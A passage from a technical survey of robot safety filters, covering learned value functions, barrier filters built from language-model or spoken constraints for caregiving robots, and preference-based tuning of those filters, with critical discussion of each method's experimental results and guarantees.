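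provided that $\gamma L_f < 1$. Here $L_\ell$ is the steepest slope of the score, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $L_f$ is the factor by which a small difference between two states can grow in one step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $L_f = 1.05$, the value function can be at most 1.8 times as steep as the score. A smooth score therefore guarantees a smooth value function. The theorem does not show that an abrupt score always spoils it, but the experiments suggest that it often does.

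The value function also has to be accurate for commands the controller is likely to propose. Earlier filters were trained mainly on the fallback policy's cautious commands, so their data included few examples of actions such as dragging the bag across the table. The new method takes half of its training data from a task controller. During operation, it evaluates 7,600 candidate commands in about 10 milliseconds.

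In a car simulation, only 41% of unfiltered runs were safe. With the smooth score, both the switching filter and the barrier filter kept every run safe, and the barrier filter's corrections were 45% smaller on average. Part of this difference arose because the smooth score made the switching filter's corrections larger. The barrier filter's corrections were about 27% smaller than those of the switching filter with the original score.

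The team then returned to the bag of Skittles, with 20 runs from each of three starting arrangements.

| Filter | Picked up safely | Spilled | Stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 62% | 0% |
| Switching, smooth score | 38% | 0% | 62% |
| Barrier condition, original score | 38% | 0% | 62% |
| Barrier condition, smooth score | 80% | 0% | 20% |

With the switching filter, every run that would have ended in a spill stalled instead. The barrier filter with the smooth score guided the arm towards a safe grip in many of these runs. It stalled in only one of the three arrangements, where its corrections sometimes moved the arm into positions that the controller's demonstrations did not cover. Sixty runs without a spill suggest a spill rate below about 5% for these arrangements. Like its predecessor, the filter has no formal guarantee.

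### From spilled to rough

Spilling suits these methods because it is an event that an annotator can label yes or no. Even so, the label depends on a chosen threshold. In the Skittles experiments, a single lost sweet counted as a failure, whereas Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy counted a spill only if more than five grains of rice fell out.

Learning a limit on rough handling would take more than still images, which don't show how hard a robot's hand presses on a patient's forearm or how suddenly it arrived. The latent state would have to include recent motion and touch, and annotators would have to judge short clips instead of single images. If they still answered yes or no, the filter could work as before. But annotators would disagree about how rough is too rough, and the classifier would learn a compromise that none of them chose.

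People could instead rate how rough each clip is, but Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues point out that people find it far easier to say whether an image shows a failure than to rate how close it is to one. The intermediate values of their smooth score come from straight lines drawn between safe and failed latent states. These values therefore reflect how the encoder arranges images, and nobody has judged a movement with a score of 0.2 to be rougher than one with 0.5.

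The smooth score also shows that a ranking alone doesn't set a cut-off. The part of training that spreads out the scores would give the same result if every score were 10 points higher, so only the yes-or-no labels fix where zero lies. A roughness score learned purely from comparisons between touches would have no such labels, so somebody would still have to pick the cut-off.

A graded score would still improve what happens after a failure. Once the first sweet has fallen, the yes-or-no classifier gives its lowest score, so losing the rest of the bag doesn't lower the value function any further. If one lost sweet scored −0.1 and an empty bag −1, the fallback policy would score higher by saving the remaining sweets. Likewise, a robot that had already gripped a patient's arm too hard would score higher by loosening its grip.

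## Limits and preferences taken from words and people

People usually say how they want to be treated. A patient might tell a robot to keep the tea away from their tablet, or to slow down near their sore arm. A spoken limit needs no labelled images, and the patient can change it at any time. But a safety filter enforces conditions on quantities such as position and speed, so software must first turn the patient's words into such a condition.

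### From a sentence to a command

Suppose the patient says "Keep the tea away from my tablet" while the arm is carrying a full cup. The sentence passes through four steps before it changes the command sent to the arm, and each step can go wrong.

| Step | Intended result | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | The cup must not pass over the tablet | The system takes "away" to mean half a metre in every direction, so the cup can no longer reach the patient |
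| Grounding, which matches words to things in the scene | The tablet's position on the blanket | The system mistakes a dark book for the tablet |
| Translation into a formula or a learned critic | A barrier function that is negative above the tablet | The forbidden zone is 3 cm too narrow |
| Enforcement | The nearest command that keeps the cup out of the zone | The arm brakes more weakly than the model assumes |

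A safety proof shows only that the robot stays inside a given safe set. If a robot is told to keep a cup of tea away from a tablet but mistakes a book for the tablet, the filter keeps the cup away from the book, as proved, and the cup may still pass over the tablet. If interpretation succeeds in 90% of cases, grounding in 95% and translation in 98%, and the errors are independent, the right limit reaches the filter in about 84% of cases, no matter how well the filter works.

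Santos, Li and colleagues (2025) measured some of these errors in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, using a wheeled robot that accepts no-go zones in words. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, draws a box around the named thing in the camera image. The system projects this box onto the floor, adds it to the failure set and updates the safety value function.

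In a simulated living room, the robot had to stay off an exercise mat with weights on it. The command to avoid the "floormat and weights" produced a forbidden zone with 0.83 times the true area. The command to avoid the "exercise station", meant to mark the same area, produced a zone with 4.04 times the true area and covered most of the room. The method only adds zones, so an area marked by mistake stays forbidden.

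The robot also keeps following the old limits until the new safe set is ready. In one test, the update took 3 seconds, long enough for the robot to travel 3 m at its top speed of 1 m/s. When the command came 12 seconds into the run, the robot could no longer avoid the mat completely, so the filter steered it off the mat as fast as possible. Where standing still is safe, a designer could make the robot wait until the new safe set is ready.

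Enforcing the zones with a filter still made a large difference. Santos and colleagues compared four methods in two simulated homes and three of them in a real room with caution tape. Only the filter that received the zones described in words respected both those zones and the physical obstacles. A planner that received the same zones but had no filter failed in all three places.

### A language model's answers as barriers

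Some limits are so obvious that nobody would think to state them, such as not carrying water over a laptop. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2025), obtain such limits from a language model, GPT-4o. Their system builds a three-dimensional map from camera images and labels the objects in it. It then queries GPT-4o about whether the held object may be above, under or around each of the other objects, whether the arm should be cautious near them, and whether the hand may rotate. The system repeats the questions about position several times and takes the majority answer.

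Each kind of answer enters the filter differently. If a position is unsafe, the software fits a smooth shape around the object, and for "above" it extends the shape upwards beyond the robot's reach. In the simplest case, the shape is an ellipsoid with the barrier function

$$h = \Big(\frac{x}{a_x}\Big)^2 + \Big(\frac{y}{a_y}\Big)^2 + \Big(\frac{z}{a_z}\Big)^2 - 1.$$

Here $x$, $y$ and $z$ are the hand's coordinates relative to the centre of the ellipsoid, and $a_x$, $a_y$ and $a_z$ are the ellipsoid's half-widths. The function is negative inside the ellipsoid and zero on its surface, so an ordinary barrier filter can keep the hand out.

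If the answer is "caution", the filter limits the approach more strictly. In one demonstration, it normally let $h$ fall at a rate of up to $h^2$, but with caution at only a quarter of that rate. The researchers chose this factor, and the language model supplies only the word, so its answer can't specify a smaller factor for a patient who finds a quarter too fast.

If the hand should not rotate, the filter adds a penalty to its objective. Brunke and colleagues used a penalty because a hard limit could leave the filter with no permitted command. As a result, the proof guarantees that the cup stays out of the space above the laptop but not that it stays upright, although tilting is the most direct way to spill the water. The penalty still reduced rotation, and the hand's median rotation speed was 75% lower with a cup of water than with a dry sponge.

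The team checked the language model against more than 50 human-written constraints. When they asked for all constraints of a scene at once, the model found 78% of those on the list, and only 29% of its answers were correct. When they asked a separate question for each pair of objects, it found 99%, and 60% of its answers were correct. At these rates, a list of 50 real constraints would come with about 33 unnecessary ones. Extra constraints are better than missing ones, but each takes away space that the robot may need. The team also reworded the questions until the accuracy on its validation data was high enough, so results may be worse on new scenes.

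On the real arm, operators steered 40 runs with each method. In the scene with a cup of water and some books, the arm violated a constraint in 70% of time steps without a filter and in 65% with a filter that only prevented collisions. With the full filter, it violated no constraints in any scene. But the team counted violations only against the constraints that its own system had generated. The results therefore show that the filter enforced those constraints, but the count would still have been zero if the system had left out the laptop.

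In a small study, the filter didn't slow down users who were moving bottles to record training data. They completed 132 tasks per hour with the filter and 120 without it. Without the filter, they violated a constraint 5% of the time.

### One critic for many sentences

Many requests do not specify the shape or distance that a formula needs. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* therefore replaces the formula with a critic, a neural network that estimates whether a command can still lead to a safe outcome. The critic works much like the latent filters of the previous section, but it also receives the constraint as a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box", so one network can handle many constraints.

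The team found that a safety instruction can have little effect when it is given directly to a robot's main controller, even if that controller already takes its tasks in words. This is probably because the controller's training data contained no similar instructions.

In a simulated task called Safe Grab, the arm had to put a block in a goal region while avoiding one or two named objects. The team tested each method in 50 scenes.

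| Filter | Runs with a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 100% |
| Critic with camera images and a sentence | 46% | 40% |
| Critic with exact object positions and a code for the constraint | 46% | 60% |

The image-based filter prevented fewer than half of the collisions and stopped the robot from finishing most of its tasks. Replacing the images and the sentence with exact information improved task success but left the collision rate unchanged, so better vision alone would not have prevented the remaining collisions in this task. Vision mattered more in a second task, wiping a table, where the collision rate was 84% without a filter, 72% with a filter using images and 48% with a filter using exact positions.

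The team also tested whether the critic responds to the words or avoids every object. They placed two objects in the scene, named one as forbidden, and had the nominal controller head for each in turn. In Safe Grab, the arm touched the unnamed object in 74% of runs and the forbidden one in 26%, so the wording clearly affected what the arm avoided. With objects that were not in the critic's training data, the figures were 60% and 52%. That difference is small enough to be chance, which is a problem for a robot working at a patient's bedside, where many objects will not have been in any training set.

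An instruction can also describe an object that isn't in the scene. In a block-stacking task, the filter received an instruction to grasp a "cube" of a certain colour, but the only object of that colour was a cylinder. In 64% of runs, it still guided the arm to the objects of the right colour in the right order. Whether this counts as a success depends on what the user meant. If a patient says "laptop" and only a tablet is on the bed, protecting the tablet is probably right, but a robot that cuts food should perhaps ask before it picks the nearest match.

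Training the critic requires a failure function, which determines whether a given scene violates the sentence. The team hoped that vision-language models could provide it, and tested eleven of them on 250 scenes with a violation and 250 without. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 was the most accurate overall, recognising 56.4% of the violations and 95.2% of the safe scenes. RoboBrain2.0-32B recognised 85.6% of the violations but also reported a violation in 64.4% of the safe scenes. A filter trained with the first model would miss many failures, and one trained with the second would block most harmless actions.

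Newer models may do better, but for these experiments the team used distances from the simulator instead. The critic has therefore learned to connect sentences with distances, and nobody has yet shown that it can learn a request such as "don't be rough", which the simulator can't measure as a distance. The team states that the filter does not guarantee that the robot obeys the sentence.

### A caregiving robot with hard and soft limits

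A system can avoid part of this problem by keeping a fixed set of hard limits and letting words supply only the soft ones. E²-CARE, presented by Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) in *Embodiment Meets Environment*, does this for robots that feed, bathe and groom people and prepare their meals. It keeps a map of the robot, the people and the objects around them, including any tool the robot is holding. The tool matters because its direction can determine whether it is dangerous, as when a knife points at a person.

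The system represents each constraint as a list of five entries: a part of the robot, the person or object concerned, the quantity to measure (usually a distance, region, orientation or speed), the rule and a number. Engineers write the hard constraints in advance. For cutting with a knife, these include staying at least 10 cm away from any person and keeping the robot's own links 5 cm apart. A language model adds the soft constraints from the task, the map and the user's stated wishes. When the robot feeds someone who is watching television, the soft constraints may keep the arm out of the person's line of sight and limit its speed to 0.1 m/s.

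In each control cycle, the filter solves one quadratic program:

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{u,\ s \geq 0}\quad & \lVert u - u_{\text{nom}}\rVert^2 + \sum_i s_i^2 \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \dot h^{\text{soft}}_i \geq -\alpha\big(h^{\text{soft}}_i\big) - s_i \quad \text{for every soft constraint } i, \\
& \dot h^{\text{hard}}_j \geq -\alpha\big(h^{\text{hard}}_j\big) \quad \text{for every hard constraint } j, \\
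& \lVert u - u_{\text{nom}}\rVert \leq \delta_u.
\end{aligned}$$

The command $u$ contains the joint speeds, $s_i$ is the slack of a soft constraint, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function of $h$, for example a constant times $h$. The last line keeps the command within $\delta_u$ of the nominal one, so that the skill stays recognizable.

Wu and colleagues intend the robot to satisfy soft constraints whenever possible, but penalizing the squared slack does not ensure this. Their program matches the speed-limit example in the section on soft constraints with a weight of 1. In that example, the hand moves at 0.3 m/s even though the person wants at most 0.1 m/s and nothing prevents the hand from slowing down further.

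Every soft constraint also has the same weight, regardless of its importance. The direction of the knife blade appears to be a soft constraint, because it comes from the language model and is missing from the fixed list for cutting. The filter may therefore turn the blade only part of the way if turning it fully would change the cutting motion too much.

The cap in the last line causes a more serious problem, because it can conflict with the hard constraints. Suppose the hand moves straight towards a motionless person at a nominal 0.5 m/s, with a required clearance of 0.1 m, $\alpha(h) = 2h$ and $\delta_u = 0.3$ m/s. At a gap of 0.2 m, the hard constraint allows at most 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 m/s, which is exactly 0.3 m/s below the nominal speed. At any smaller gap, the hard constraint requires a lower speed than the cap allows, so the program has no solution, even with slack in the soft constraints.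 With $\delta_u$ at 0.5 m/s or more, the filter could at least stop the hand. A designer who wants to limit interference could instead penalise large deviations, since a penalty never rules out a command.

Wu and colleagues say that the filter guarantees certified safety, meaning that safety is mathematically proven. The proof needs a correct value for $\dot h$ as well as a solution to the program, but the system calculates $\dot h$ only from the robot's own motion. If the person leans in steadily at 0.2 m/s while the controller keeps pushing forward, the gap in the example shrinks towards zero, using up the 10 cm of clearance. It helps that the system detects people in about 4 milliseconds and then backs away, but the inequality doesn't account for how they move next.

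#### What the tests measured

The team first tested the language model's constraints alone, with a perfect map of the scene, and compared them with a list of correct constraints written by three people. Depending on the task, 86% to 91% of the generated constraints were correct, and the system found 89% to 95% of those on the list. The quadratic program does not include the listed constraints that the system missed.

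The team then simulated whole tasks with a seven-joint arm. The table gives the average share of time steps in which all constraints held.

| Scenario | E²-CARE | E²-CARE with perfect perception | Same skills without added constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding a person who watches television | 96.1% | 100.0% | 34.8% |
| Feeding a person at a shared table | 90.0% | 95.2% | 35.8% |
| Cooking near the patient | 92.0% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
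| Cooking with a carer present | 82.8% | 89.1% | 30.7% |
| Bathing a person in a bathtub chair | 75.2% | 83.1% | 33.6% |
| Bathing a person in bed | 65.9% | 73.5% | 41.6% |
| Combing the hair of a person who watches television | 87.0% | 96.6% | 38.4% |
| Combing the hair of a person who talks to a carer | 85.3% | 95.7% | 33.3% |

The constraints clearly change what the robot does. But when it bathed a person in bed, it violated at least one constraint in about a third of the time steps. Perfect perception would have improved results by only about 7 percentage points on average, so much of the shortfall in bathing has other causes, such as wrong constraints, conflicts between them or the squared slack. The figures combine hard and soft constraints, so they don't show how often the robot violated a hard one.

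Wu and colleagues also tested Brunke and colleagues' method in these scenes, where it scored between 42.5% and 72.0%. They report that it often ignored people and invented constraints, some of which left the robot stuck. This is plausible given the many unnecessary constraints in the earlier test, though the method was designed for scenes where only the robot moves.

In the user study, five people per scenario tried real robots that fed them at a shared table or prepared food beside them. They rated the robot's safety, the appropriateness of its behaviour and their own satisfaction from 1 to 7. At the table, all three ratings were significantly higher with the constraints than without, for both robots tested. In the kitchen, the robot held a knife, so the team did not test it without constraints because that was too dangerous. The participants were 20 to 26 years old, so we can infer little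 from their ratings about frail or frightened patients, and feeling safe near a robot is weak evidence that it is safe.

A minimum distance makes no sense when food enters the mouth, so the robot switches to a compliant controller that uses force measurements, and an emergency stop triggers if the force exceeds a fixed limit. The system generates its constraints only once per skill, which takes about 2 seconds, so a patient who says "slower" halfway through a mouthful may have to wait for the next skill. Wu and colleagues limit their safety claim to the controller and say that end-to-end safety depends on perception and on errors in the earlier modules.

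### Comparing settings instead of describing them

Someone who can't say how fast is too fast may still know which of two handovers was more pleasant. For the arm, a designer could let the patient compare handovers made with different values of $\alpha$, which sets how early the hand slows down. The proof holds whichever value the patient picks, as long as the designer offers only values that the motors can follow.

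Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, use comparisons to tune the filter of a four-legged robot that walks between obstacles. The filter enforces the barrier condition with extra margins:

$$\dot h \geq -\alpha h + \varphi\lVert b\rVert^2 + m_1 + m_2\lVert u\rVert.$$

As before, $b$ measures how strongly the command affects $\dot h$. The term with $\varphi$ allows for differences between commanded and actual motion, and the terms with $m_1$ and $m_2$ allow for errors in the measured obstacle positions. The user's choices determine all four numbers. The search covers a grid of 13,310 combinations, far too many to try them all.

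The learning method assigns each combination an unknown usefulness $r$ and assumes that the user's answers are noisy. The probability that the user prefers setting 1 to setting 2 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)/c}},$$

where $c$ describes how inconsistent the user is. If the two settings differ by exactly $c$, the user picks the better one 73% of the time. The method also assumes that similar settings have similar usefulness, so one answer provides information about many untried combinations.

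The user also labels each run as safe or unsafe, because comparisons alone don't show which settings are unacceptable. The method treats a setting as unsafe if its usefulness is below zero, and tries a new setting only if its estimated usefulness, minus half the estimate's standard deviation, is above zero. Under the method's own model, such a setting can still have up to a 31% chance of being unsafe. Cosner and colleagues accept this because every setting keeps some form of the barrier condition, and they regard an "unsafe" run as undesirable rather than catastrophic.

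They accept it for practical reasons. A theorem guarantees that any violation is bounded if $m_1$ and $m_2$ are large enough, but with the values the team estimated were required, the simulated robot stayed safe and made no progress towards its goal. The estimate for $m_2$ was 0.485 and the largest value in the search was 0.05, so none of the settings searched met the estimated requirement. Those settings may still be safe, since the requirement assumes the worst case, but the proof no longer shows that they are.

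The user compared 90 settings in simulation, then 21 indoors and 9 on grass. The search found a setting with which the robot walked between the obstacles, though there were minor violations in simulation during the search. The preferred $\alpha$ rose from 3 in simulation to 4 indoors and 5 outdoors, so the robot could approach obstacles faster each time. These results show which of the tested settings one person liked best on one course, but not why. The person considered both progress and caution, and nobody recorded how much weight each received. The reason for a preference may also be temporary, as when a patient chooses a fast handover because they are thirsty.

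### Weights that cannot overturn a rule

A robot can also learn something dangerous from comparisons. Some drivers like to roll through stop signs, and a car that learned only from their choices might do the same. In *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) prevent this by writing the rule in signal temporal logic and using the comparisons to adjust only the weights inside it.

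The rule for a gentle handover from the section on graded preferences can illustrate the method. It required the force on the patient to stay at or below 5 N and the patient's grip on the cup to reach 3 N. With positive weights $w_F$ and $w_G$, the score becomes

$$r = \min\{\,w_F\,(5 - F_{\max}),\ w_G\,(G_{\max} - 3)\,\},$$

where $F_{\max}$ is the peak force and $G_{\max}$ the strongest grip, both in newtons.

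| Handover | Peak force | Strongest grip | Score with equal weights of 1 | Score with $w_F = 0.2$, $w_G = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 N | 6 N | 1 | 0.2 |
| B | 2 N | 3.5 N | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 6 N | 8 N | −1 | −0.2 |

With equal weights, A ranks above B. If the patient prefers B, learning can lower $w_F$ until the order changes. The score is the smaller of the two terms, so a lower weight makes the force matter more. Handover C breaks the force limit, so its force margin is negative, and no positive weight can make it positive. C therefore ranks below A and B whatever the patient prefers. The same argument works for longer formulas, because taking minimums and maximums of the weighted terms also preserves the sign.

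A rule that requires a full stop is met only at a speed of exactly zero, so even a perfect stop has a margin of zero, and no weight can distinguish one good stop from another. Karagulle and colleagues replace this condition with a term that is infinitely positive when the car has stopped and infinitely negative when it hasn't. The remaining conditions then rank the legal stops.

Eight people each compared 50 pairs of simulated drives at a stop sign and 50 at a pedestrian crossing, all of which obeyed the rules. On comparisons held back from training, the method predicted the person's choice 77.0% of the time at the stop sign and 91.4% at the crossing, about as well as or slightly better than two standard methods. Some people contradicted themselves when they answered the same questions twice, and every method predicted their choices less well.

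The methods differed more when the team paired legal drives with illegal ones, using one participant's data. After training on legal drives alone, the standard methods ranked the legal drive higher in only 40% and 31% of pairs, which is worse than chance. With illegal examples in the training data, they reached 87% and 100%. The weighted rule scored 100% in both cases, as the proof requires. Because it doesn't need illegal examples, it could help a car maker that has few realistic recordings of illegal driving.

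The original study tried random weights, which may miss the best ones. In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) find weights that agree with as many comparisons as possible. They first remove the parts of the formula that cannot affect a run's score. They then take logarithms, which turn the product of a weight and a margin into a sum, so a standard solver can handle the problem. The method also learns from full rankings and from demonstrations.

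The guarantee in both papers covers only the ranking, so a robot still needs a controller that finds and carries out a highly ranked movement. If every available movement breaks the rule, the learned weights determine which violation ranks highest. With the weights in the table's last column, a handover that squeezes the patient with 10 N scores −1 and one in which the grip reaches only 1 N scores −2, so the squeeze ranks higher, though it would rank lower with equal weights. A hard filter behind the controller is therefore still necessary wherever breaking the rule would be dangerous.

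Fixed rules also limit what the comparisons can reveal. If a patient with weak hands consistently prefers handover C because the cup feels secure, no positive weights can reproduce that choice, and the method stops trying to fit those pairs. The designer should examine them, because they may mean that 5 N is the wrong limit for this patient. The participants in the driving study could not disagree with the rule in this way, because every drive they saw obeyed it.
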